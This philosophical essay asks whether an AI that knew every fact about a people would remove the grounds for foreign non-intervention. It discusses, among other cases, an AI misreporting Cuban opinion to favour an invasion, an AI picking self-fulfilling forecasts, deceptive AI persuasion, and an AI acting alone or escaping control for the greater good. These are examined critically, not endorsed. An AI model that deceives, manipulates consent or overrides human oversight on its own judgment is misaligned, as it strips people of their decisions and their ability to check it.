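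A small experiment suggests that AI interviewers can at least get people to talk. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students in Denmark to a text interview with either an AI or a trained but inexpert human. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out roughly 65% more text. However, these students risked little by talking, and longer answers are not necessarily more honest.

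Interviews could also help an AI learn how a community's institutions came about, which the survey tests do not measure. An AI could read a country's newspapers, laws and court records in every language its people use, far faster than a team of historians. But it would miss a bargain that two politicians never wrote down, unless one of them, or somebody they told, was willing to talk about it. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) describes a method that would suit this work, in which researchers give the AI an agenda and ground rules and it conducts the interviews by text or voice.

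### Limits that better data could remove

Many of these failures occur because some peoples have left far less text and survey data than others. In both the climate and the life-satisfaction studies, the models made larger errors for poorer countries with fewer internet users. Accuracy also varies within countries. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites research in Singapore that found simulations more accurate for people who were young, male, Chinese and Christian.

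Political bias may be partly correctable too. *Diagnosing Korean-Language LLM Political Bias via Census-Grounded Agent Simulation* (2026) compared four models' simulated voters with the official results of six South Korean elections. Without correction, 82% of the simulated moderates chose progressive candidates. Rewording the instructions cut this to 59%. The simulations also showed much less regional division than real Korean elections, so an official relying on them could have judged the national mood roughly correctly but missed a serious split between provinces.

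Making models larger may not be enough to supply the missing knowledge. Chen and colleagues found that the most capable models they tested stereotyped people at least as strongly as the smallest one. Stronger models have come out since, but they too will have little information about a people that nobody has surveyed or written about. When Pataranutaporn and colleagues gave a model research findings from under-represented countries, its predictions improved substantially but remained imperfect.

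Somebody has to collect such findings first. According to *The Global Representativeness Index* (2026), the World Values Survey interviews many people in each country, but its choice of countries covers only a fraction of the world's population mix. Afrobarometer, a regional survey, interviewed 53,444 people in 39 countries, or about 1,370 in each. A simple random sample of that size has a margin of error of under 3 percentage points for a whole country, but a minority making up 5% of the population would supply only about 70 respondents, with a margin of about 12 points. Better coverage and larger samples take money and effort, and AI interviewers could make them cheaper.

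### Limits that might remain

Tacit knowledge seems a more lasting obstacle because people cannot put it into words, but an AI can acquire some of it if the practice leaves enough traces. Language models, for example, learned to put English adjectives in the right order from examples, without anyone having to state the rule. The old farmer's knowledge of his valley leaves very few traces, but an AI that had observed fifty years of boundary quarrels there might predict the next feud as well as he does. An AI could therefore acquire even this kind of knowledge in principle, though it may have to watch people closely to do so.

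Preference falsification is harder to overcome because it corrupts the data. Suppose 80% of a country's people say they support the president, but only 40% actually do. A model that learns from newspapers, public posts and polls will estimate support at 80%, and a new poll will appear to confirm it. If a second country produced the same texts and polls with 80% sincere support, a model using only those sources could not tell the two apart, however much computing power it had.

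An AI could learn opinions that people hide in public if it had data from list experiments or knew what people tell their sisters in private. In principle, the only opinions it could not learn are those that nobody ever expresses or acts on. Some of these might matter a great deal, since a voter could reveal one for the first time in a secret ballot.

Predictions can also change what they predict. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) give the example of an election forecast that prompts voters to help the underdog. They imagine an AI that can foresee everything except how the world will respond to its own use.

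An AI that understands how people respond to its forecast may still be able to publish an accurate one. Suppose 70% of a people would welcome foreign troops if the published forecast were 0%, and that this share falls by 4 points for every 10 points added to the forecast. If the AI published a forecast of 70%, only 42% would welcome the troops, but if it published 50%, the forecast would be correct. If instead 60% would welcome the troops when the forecast is below 50%, and 40% would when it is 50% or more, every published forecast would be wrong. The AI could still know both of these figures and keep its prediction secret, so the problem limits what it can announce more than what it can know.

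Sometimes more than one forecast would come true. In the village where everyone hates the government but only Ana is willing to protest alone, suppose the villagers believe whatever the AI predicts. If it predicts that all ten will be in the square, all ten will come. If it predicts that only one will be there, only Ana will come. Both forecasts would be accurate, and by choosing between them the AI would decide whether the village revolts.

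The last obstacle is that a people may not have made up its mind. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) trains models to predict how the values of Chinese and American respondents change from one survey to the next, using earlier answers and information about major events. But in September 1978 Nicaragua's opposition had yet to agree on a programme, so an AI with better data and methods could have predicted the programme more accurately but could not have known it. If the outcome depended on small accidents, such as who came to a meeting, even the best forecast might have been no more than 60% certain. Of the four obstacles, this is the clearest limit in principle, though whether an excellent prediction would be an adequate substitute for knowledge is a separate question.

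### Checking an AI's claim to know

Suppose an AI correctly tells American officials that 70% of Cubans would welcome an American intervention. Neither the officials nor Cubans can follow its reasoning from millions of documents. Unless the officials have some other reason to trust the AI, they still do not know what Cubans want, even though the AI does. If they act on the figure, they are relying on their judgement of the AI, which may be as poorly informed as their old judgement of Cuba.

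An AI's answers can look sensible and still be wrong. When Wang asked a model about same-sex couples' right to adopt, it ranked European countries nearly backwards, because in that question a high number meant disagreement. Only a comparison with real survey results revealed the problem. Stating in words what each end of the scale meant largely removed such errors.

Chen and colleagues propose testing such systems before anyone relies on them. A tester would compare the systems' predictions with real people's answers, separately for individuals and for groups, and check whether they beat a simple method that needs no AI. Anyone who wants to trust an AI about an entire people should require further checks. The AI should record its predictions before the results are known, since the results may otherwise be in its training data. The results should come from a source the AI's makers do not control,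 such as a certified election, and the makers should publish its failures as well as its successes.

A record like this could build confidence fairly quickly. Suppose an observer thinks the AI is equally likely to get 90% of such predictions right or only 60%, which is no better than a simple rule would do. Each correct prediction multiplies the odds in favour of the 90% rate by 1.5, and each wrong one divides them by 4. If the first five predictions are all right, the observer should be about 88% confident in the 90% rate. If 18 of the first 20 are right, she should be about 99% confident.

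Nearly all these predictions would concern countries where people can vote and speak freely. An AI might have an excellent record in Sweden and Kenya and still repeat the official line about Cuba, where people have more reason to hide their views. The best evidence would be predictions about closed countries. A neutral body could keep these predictions sealed until the country held a free election or opened its archives, which would also prevent the predictions from affecting the outcome. But dictatorships seldom open up, so this record might take decades to build. List experiments with placebos could provide a weaker check in the meantime.

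A government that wants to intervene also has a motive to consult an AI that is likely to support intervention and to publish only the answers that do. The AI's record would be more convincing if independent testers kept it and people from the country concerned could examine and challenge the predictions. The simplest check would be to ask them directly. If they can answer safely, the outsider hardly needs an AI to tell it whether they agree. The AI's claim about their views is most useful when they can't answer safely, but that is also when it is hardest to verify.

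### The price of knowing

How much an AI would have to intrude depends on what it is trying to learn. It might need honest interviews with only a thousand or so volunteers to estimate how many Cubans would accept an intervention. But it might have to read private messages, listen to conversations and follow people's movements for years to learn the unspoken rules of a valley, or what people say when they think no official can hear.

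Volunteers can at least know what they are agreeing to. Anthropic, for example, tells participants how it plans to use their answers before they agree to an interview. But a transcript of someone criticising her government for two hours would still be valuable to the secret police, and *AInterviewer* (2026) warns that researchers who use general-purpose commercial chatbots as interviewers have too little control over the data to guarantee confidentiality.

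To see through preference falsification by surveillance, an AI would have to watch people secretly, and so without their consent. If Cubans knew that a foreign AI was reading their messages, they would write more carefully, and the AI would again be studying what people say for an audience. Secret surveillance would not count as intervention on McMahan's definition if the watchers meant only to learn, but it could still wrong the people watched. In the Anthropic interviews, 13% of people raised surveillance and privacy as a worry about AI. The share was 17% in Western Europe and 7% in East Asia. The lower figure may mean that East Asians mind surveillance less, or that the people who mind it most were less willing to discuss it with a company's AI.

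## Which grounds for non-intervention would survive a fully informed AI?

Suppose a foreign government had an AI that knew every fact about Cuba, including what each Cuban privately thinks of the regime, the Americans and the neighbours. The AI could still be wrong about morality. It also might not want Cubans to do well, and people might be unable to tell whether it was reporting honestly.

Some grounds for staying out would disappear. Mill thought people usually know their own circumstances better than any outsider does. The AI would know a Cuban's circumstances, for example, at least as well as she does, and would know far more about everyone else's. Mill also thought outsiders must wait until a people's struggle shows how much they will sacrifice for freedom, but the AI would know this without a revolt.

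| Ground for staying out | With a fully informed AI | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A people judges its own affairs best | Falls | The AI judges the facts at least as well |
| Only a people's own struggle shows what it wants | Falls | The AI already knows |
| Outsiders must presume that a government fits its people | Falls or stands | It falls if it rests on ignorance and stands if it rests on respect |
| Officials misjudge their welcome, so they need a firm rule | Stands for now | Others must first be able to check the AI's accuracy and motives |
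| A people learns to keep its freedom by winning it | Stands, if true | Knowing about a skill does not give it to anyone else |
| People are attached to their own institutions | Changes | The AI knows how strong the attachment is |
| The decision belongs to the people | Stands | Knowing what is best does not give an outsider the right to decide |

The firm rule survives because a fully informed AI would know how welcome the troops would be but might misreport it. If the AI wanted an invasion, or served people who did, it could know that 60% of Cubans would welcome American troops and say 80%. The rule would then protect other people from an intervener whose claims they cannot check, rather than protect officials from their own errors. It would lose most of its purpose if independent testers could establish that the AI was accurate and honest.

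Mill's claim that people learn freedom by winning it does not depend on an outsider's ignorance. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a similar loss of skill in hospitals that rely on AI diagnosis. Young radiologists learn to see what the AI sees, while older ones lose skills they no longer use and catch fewer of the errors the AI misses. Citizens might likewise become worse at making political decisions if an AI kept making them correctly for them. A fully informed AI could predict whether this would happen, so people would no longer have to argue about Mill's claim in the abstract.

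Walzer's objection to the Swedish chemical assumes that the Swedes know how well the chemical would work, so further knowledge could not answer the objection. Making the AI Cuban would not answer it either. Renzo points out that revolutions usually start with a small group, such as the Bolsheviks or the Sandinistas, which the rest of the people has not authorised. He thinks such a group must respect the people's self-determination just as a foreign army must. By the same reasoning, an AI that belongs to a party in Havana must respect it too.

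### Could a prediction replace consent?

An outsider who wants to respect a people's decision has to know what the people decided. The value-based grounds therefore depend on facts too, and an AI could supply some of them.

Renzo considers peoples whose governments stop them from telling foreigners what they want. If such a people has already decided whether it wants intervention, he thinks outsiders should follow the best evidence of its decision. If there is strong enough evidence that it decided in favor, he thinks respect for its self-determination requires them to intervene. A government may also block the debate or referendum in which the people would have decided, leaving no decision to discover. Renzo would then allow an intervention that fits what the people agreed to in the past and what it would agree to now, given the values it actually has.

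Renzo suggests that outsiders could gauge this hypothetical consent through opinion surveys, like one the International Committee of the Red Cross conducted in 12 war-torn countries, although he admits that such surveys are partial and imprecise. A fully informed AI would gauge consent much better. It could also answer narrower questions, which matter because a people might authorise one country to intervene but not another, or accept a no-fly zone but reject air raids. Renzo's argument would therefore permit some interventions for which consent is now too uncertain.

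But for Renzo, hypothetical consent only shows that an intervention is compatible with a people's values, and he relies on it when the people has given no answer, now or in the past. He does not claim that it changes what outsiders may do in the way that actual consent does. Suppose a surgeon knows for certain that her patient would agree to an operation. She should operate if he is unconscious and dying, but if he is awake and she puts him to sleep without asking, he has a serious complaint. Citizens, including some of the winner's own supporters, would similarly object if their government cancelled an election because an AI had correctly predicted the winner.

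People sometimes act without asking because they expect the other person would agree. A man may borrow his sister's umbrella without phoning her because he knows she won't mind. But little is at stake and he can return the umbrella, whereas a foreign government can't undo an invasion.

The AI's own abilities would also make it harder to excuse acting on a prediction of what people want instead of asking them. A system that knows what Cubans say in private presumably has some access to their homes or phones, and it might be able to use it to ask them. If it could do so safely, it could not claim that they were out of reach. Predicted consent would then matter mainly in emergencies, such as a massacre that will be over by morning, and for people too young or too ill to answer.

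A predicted refusal is different from predicted consent, because staying out does not require anyone's permission. Parry describes an unconscious patient who has left no instructions but whose doctor knows he is deeply religious and fiercely independent. If the doctor can confidently predict that he would refuse treatment, respect for him seems to require leaving him untreated. Likewise, if an AI knew that Cubans would refuse an American intervention, the United States could not excuse intervening by saying that nobody had been able to ask them. Full knowledge would strengthen the case for staying out in such situations.

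Someone would still have to tell the AI which prediction to make. Suppose 35% of Cubans would say yes to an intervention if asked tomorrow, 60% would after a month of uncensored news, and 45% would if that news also covered interventions that went badly. Renzo insists on the people's actual values, not idealised ones, but all three figures might be compatible with those values. The figures differ in how much Cubans would learn before answering.

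### What the facts would leave open

The demos problem, the question of whose answers should count, would also remain. Parry illustrates it with a proposal to cap players' salaries in British professional football. If only fans of the richest clubs voted, they would reject the cap, because their teams would lose most from it. If fans of every club voted, they would approve it. If all British citizens voted, they would reject it, because they want the best players to come to Britain. An AI could predict all three results exactly without knowing which vote should count. Holding another vote to settle this would not help, since someone would first have to choose who took part in it.

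Interventions raise the same problem of who should have a say. If every member of the state has one, a majority that is persecuting a minority can vote to continue. If everyone seriously affected by the intervention has one, people in neighbouring countries may also get a vote. Parry adds that citizens of the intervening state may deserve a say too, since they pay for the war.

Renzo would exclude people who are responsible for the abuses, including those who could have helped prevent them at a reasonable cost to themselves but did not. A fully informed AI would be very useful here, because it could distinguish shopkeepers who stayed silent out of fear from those who did so because business was good. But that information would not settle what counts as a reasonable cost. If a shopkeeper would have lost a tenth of her customers by speaking out, someone still has to make a moral judgement about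 whether she should have spoken out.

Even after settling who counts, outsiders would have to combine conflicting answers. Suppose an intervention would give each of 100 people 1 unit of benefit and do 40 units of expected harm to innocent bystanders. Thirty of the 100 want the intervention and 70 refuse it. A majority rule forbids it, while a rule that requires only one willing beneficiary permits it because the total benefit of 100 exceeds the harm. Parry's own proposal counts only the benefit to people who want the intervention, and forbids it because 30 is less than 40. But he also gives less weight to harm that the people at risk agree to bear. If bystanders who face half of the harm agreed, and their share counted for nothing, the remaining 20 units would no longer outweigh the benefit of 30. The AI could supply every number in this example, but whether the intervention is permitted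 would still depend on which rule people chose.

A people's opinions, taken together, may not form a coherent view. Suppose a third of Cubans think that their government's crimes are bad enough to justify foreign intervention and that the Americans would leave afterwards, so they support it. Another third agree about the crimes but think the Americans would stay, so they oppose it. The last third think the Americans would leave but that the crimes are not bad enough, so they oppose it too. Two-thirds accept each of the reasons for intervening, but two-thirds oppose intervention.

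Renzo, who draws on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, thinks a people governs itself when its members act together, for example by voting or debating what to do. He denies that a people's will is simply the sum of its members' opinions. Cubans who discovered their disagreement in a public debate might work out a condition most of them could accept, such as a fixed date for the troops to leave. The AI might foresee this compromise, but the Cubans would not yet have made it.

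Some outcomes may also be impossible to rank. Emerton and Handfield argue in *Humanitarian Intervention and the Modern State System* (2015) that a state's sovereignty helps form people's interests as well as protecting them. For instance, a Cuban mother may hope her daughter will become a doctor in the state health service, but under different institutions she might have hoped her daughter would own a clinic. Each hope makes sense within a particular way of life, so neither is a neutral standard for comparing the two ways of life. Emerton and Handfield conclude that the situations before and after an intervention will often be incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure of value.

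This is different from two outcomes being equally good. If Cuban life before and after an intervention were exactly equal in value, giving every family an extra $100 afterwards would make life after it better than life before. If the $100 would not do that, the two were not equal. An AI could know everything about both and still have no ranking to report.

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, a paper on how AI systems can help people, London and Heidari (2023) also object to putting every part of a life on one scale. However, they hold that everyone has a right to function above a minimum level in several distinct areas of life. People who are starving or being murdered are below any plausible minimum, so incommensurability is a weak objection to rescuing them, though a better one to replacing an ordinary dictatorship.

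Like ignorance, incommensurability does not by itself favour staying out. Emerton and Handfield therefore also rely on reasons to be conservative when outcomes are incommensurable, and on the difficulty of restoring institutions once an intervener has overthrown them. A critic could reply that if neither outcome is better, a foreign government does nothing wrong by choosing either. But it is then especially hard to see why the foreign government should choose, because there is no right answer it could claim to have found, as an expert who overrules people can.

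### Arguments about AI itself

Trivedi and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligent AI could predict every reaction to its own actions. They still object to it acting alone, because open societies require that people be able to challenge important decisions through recognised procedures. These procedures let people contribute private information, contest the outcome and demand a justification. A fully informed AI would learn nothing from the private information. But a woman who would lose her home because of a decision still seems entitled to hear the reasons for it and argue against it, even if the AI could predict everything she would say.

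Trivedi and colleagues argue partly from results. They say that an arrangement can coordinate people only while those people accept it, because otherwise they resist it or withdraw. A fully informed AI could predict the resistance and count it against the arrangement. Trivedi and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that legitimacy limits which solutions are admissible and is not a preference to weigh against efficiency. They support this mainly by citing political philosophers such as Jürgen Habermas and John Rawls, so it will not persuade someone who thinks only results matter. Their argument also fits democracies better than dictatorships. An AI that removed a dictator would not bypass any open procedure for challenging his decisions, because he allows none. It would bypass such a procedure if it then imposed a constitution without letting the people debate it.

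Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether experts or the people affected should choose the norms that AI systems follow. They divide the reasons for letting the people choose into instrumental ones (the results will be better) and non-instrumental ones (imposing norms on people is wrong in itself).

The instrumental case for non-intervention is much weaker against a fully informed AI than against ordinary experts. People may know better than experts what is good for them, but not better than such an AI. Large groups can also be good at finding right answers. For example, if 101 voters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But an AI that already knew the answer would not need them to vote.

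Steingrüber and Baum think the non-instrumental case also depends on uncertainty, which would make it less secure than it looks. Their example is an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its makers disapprove of it. The makers have not coerced the user if she can easily buy meat some other way, but if she can't, they may have, and they need a justification. Steingrüber and Baum say that certainty about what ought to be done would justify the coercion, and that people need a democratic justification only because they lack this certainty. A foreign intervention leaves people even less choice than the assistant does, since most cannot move abroad to escape a new constitution.

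If Steingrüber and Baum are right, the value-based grounds for non-intervention also rest on a kind of ignorance, in this case about morality. A fully informed AI would not remove this ignorance, because it knows only facts about the community. If it also knew what ought to be done, all things considered, it would know whether a people's right to decide outweighs the good that an intervention would do. That would settle the argument, but not necessarily in favour of intervention. The AI might conclude with certainty that outsiders should stay out, as Walzer does when he rejects the Swedish chemical.

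In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks its models not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, even when a model is confident in its reasoning. Although this request concerns human oversight rather than intervention in another country, its justification is similar to the case for a firm rule to constrain biased officials. Anthropic explains that current models may have mistaken beliefs, a limited understanding of their situation or flawed values. Full information would remove the first two problems, but an AI with flawed values could use it to do more harm.

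Anthropic gives oversight this priority for the current period of AI development, while people are still developing other safeguards. That argument allows AIs more independence once people can verify their values. The document also says that Claude should treat the people it helps as intelligent adults who can determine what is good for them. Like Walzer's presumption, this could mean either that people usually judge their own good correctly or that outsiders should respect their judgement whether or not it is correct.

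OpenAI's approach may rely more on obedience. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude's new constitution* describes it as making the models obey orders, and reports that some people prefer this because an AI with long-term goals of its own might decide to escape human control for the greater good. This is the commenter's description, not OpenAI's. The worry would still apply to a fully informed AI, which might be more tempted to act alone if it knew exactly how to bring about the greater good. But an AI that obeys orders is only as restrained as the people giving them, so if officials in Washington ordered it to plan an invasion, a firm rule against intervention would have to restrain the officials.

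### Consent after an AI has argued its case

An outsider that wants a people's consent may try to win it by argument. Honest argument is not intervention under McMahan's definition, and campaigns before a referendum do not usually invalidate the result. But an AI could argue much better than the people it was talking to.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. In their main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues they would argue about and were paid to research them. They raised agreement by about 8 points more than a conversation about a neutral subject did, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points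 more than the debaters did. Among people who had initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% for the different kinds of human persuader.

Suppose that 40% of Cubans favour an intervention, and that everyone opposed to it talks to an AI with the same success. If no supporter changes sides, support rises to about 69%. These assumptions are generous, because the participants were volunteers discussing British policies, and people may be harder to move when a war could kill their families. Human persuaders with the same access would also produce a majority, of between 54% and 60%, but the AI has the practical advantage that it could talk to everyone at once.

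When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's average effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. If an intervener won a narrow majority through this kind of persuasion, the majority could easily disappear while its troops were still in the country. The intervener should therefore ask people again, especially if it plans a long occupation.

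Participants were also poor at detecting false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a persuader's claims were inaccurate and how strongly people suspected it of making things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A fully informed AI would know which of its claims about Cuba were false, so using the false ones would be deliberate deception, and any consent it obtained that way would be invalid.

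An AI could also mislead people with true claims. The unrestricted AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and an AI could choose 37 truths that all favour intervention. When the researchers made an AI write at human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Slowing an AI down might therefore give people more chance to think of objections, but it would not give them the facts the AI left out. A rival AI could supply those facts, but Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if both sides have equally good systems, the companies that build them can influence the outcome by deciding which positions the systems will argue for.

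A fully informed AI makes the problem worse because it could predict how each Cuban would respond to each argument. For some people, one honest conversation might lead to a yes and another to a no, so their answer would depend on which conversation the AI chose to have. A better test of consent is whether people would still agree after hearing the best case against the intervention and having time to think about it. The AI could predict this too, but people should actually hear both sides, for the same reason they should actually vote. The test should apply equally to refusals, since a dictator could use the same systems to persuade his subjects to reject a rescue.

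### If only results matter

The strongest challenge to the value-based grounds is the view that self-determination is valuable only for its results. Renzo reports that McMahan later argued that familiar principles of just war, especially proportionality, make a separate consent requirement unnecessary. On this view, a fully informed AI would learn nothing from a people's refusal of intervention.

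This view is attractive when respecting a refusal would do great harm. Suppose the AI knows that a government will torture 2,000 prisoners to death over the next ten years, that removing its leaders would stop this without hurting anyone else, and that 55% of the population would refuse the plan. It would be hard to tell a prisoner's daughter that her father must die because of the 55%. Renzo could accept the rescue but would say the rescuers might owe the people an apology, while someone who cares only about results would see nothing to apologise for.

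Defenders of this view can also question the intuition that even kind and competent colonial rule is wrong. Real colonial powers were often cruel, ignorant and greedy, so people have learned to distrust anyone who claims to rule others for their own good. That distrust may persist even when they imagine a ruler with none of these faults. The objection has some force, because nobody has ever met a fully informed and benevolent foreign ruler. But it does not show that the intuition is wrong, and people have similar intuitions in more familiar cases. Many parents who know that an adult daughter is about to make a bad marriage still think the choice is hers.

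Even if only results matter, a fully informed AI might often recommend staying out. It would count Cubans' attachment to their institutions and the resentment they would feel towards foreigners. Some good results may also depend on people acting for themselves, such as the promises Nicaragua's rebels made to one another, or the habits Mill thought people acquire by winning their freedom. But the AI would weigh these benefits against those of intervening, and would intervene whenever they were smaller.

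An AI that was unsure whether only results matter could weigh that view against the view that the decision belongs to the people. Steingrüber and Baum mention a rule for this, maximising expected choiceworthiness, which multiplies an action's value under each moral view by the probability that the view is right, then adds the results. Suppose the AI is 60% confident in the first view, under which an intervention is worth 10 units, and 40% confident in the second, under which it is worth −20 because the people have refused. The expected value is 6 − 8 = −2, so the AI should stay out even though it thinks the people's refusal probably has no weight of its own. If the intervention were worth −10 under the second view, the total would be 6 − 4 = 2, and the AI should intervene. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can compare different moral views on a common scale, and the AI could not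 learn how to do so from any fact about Cubans.
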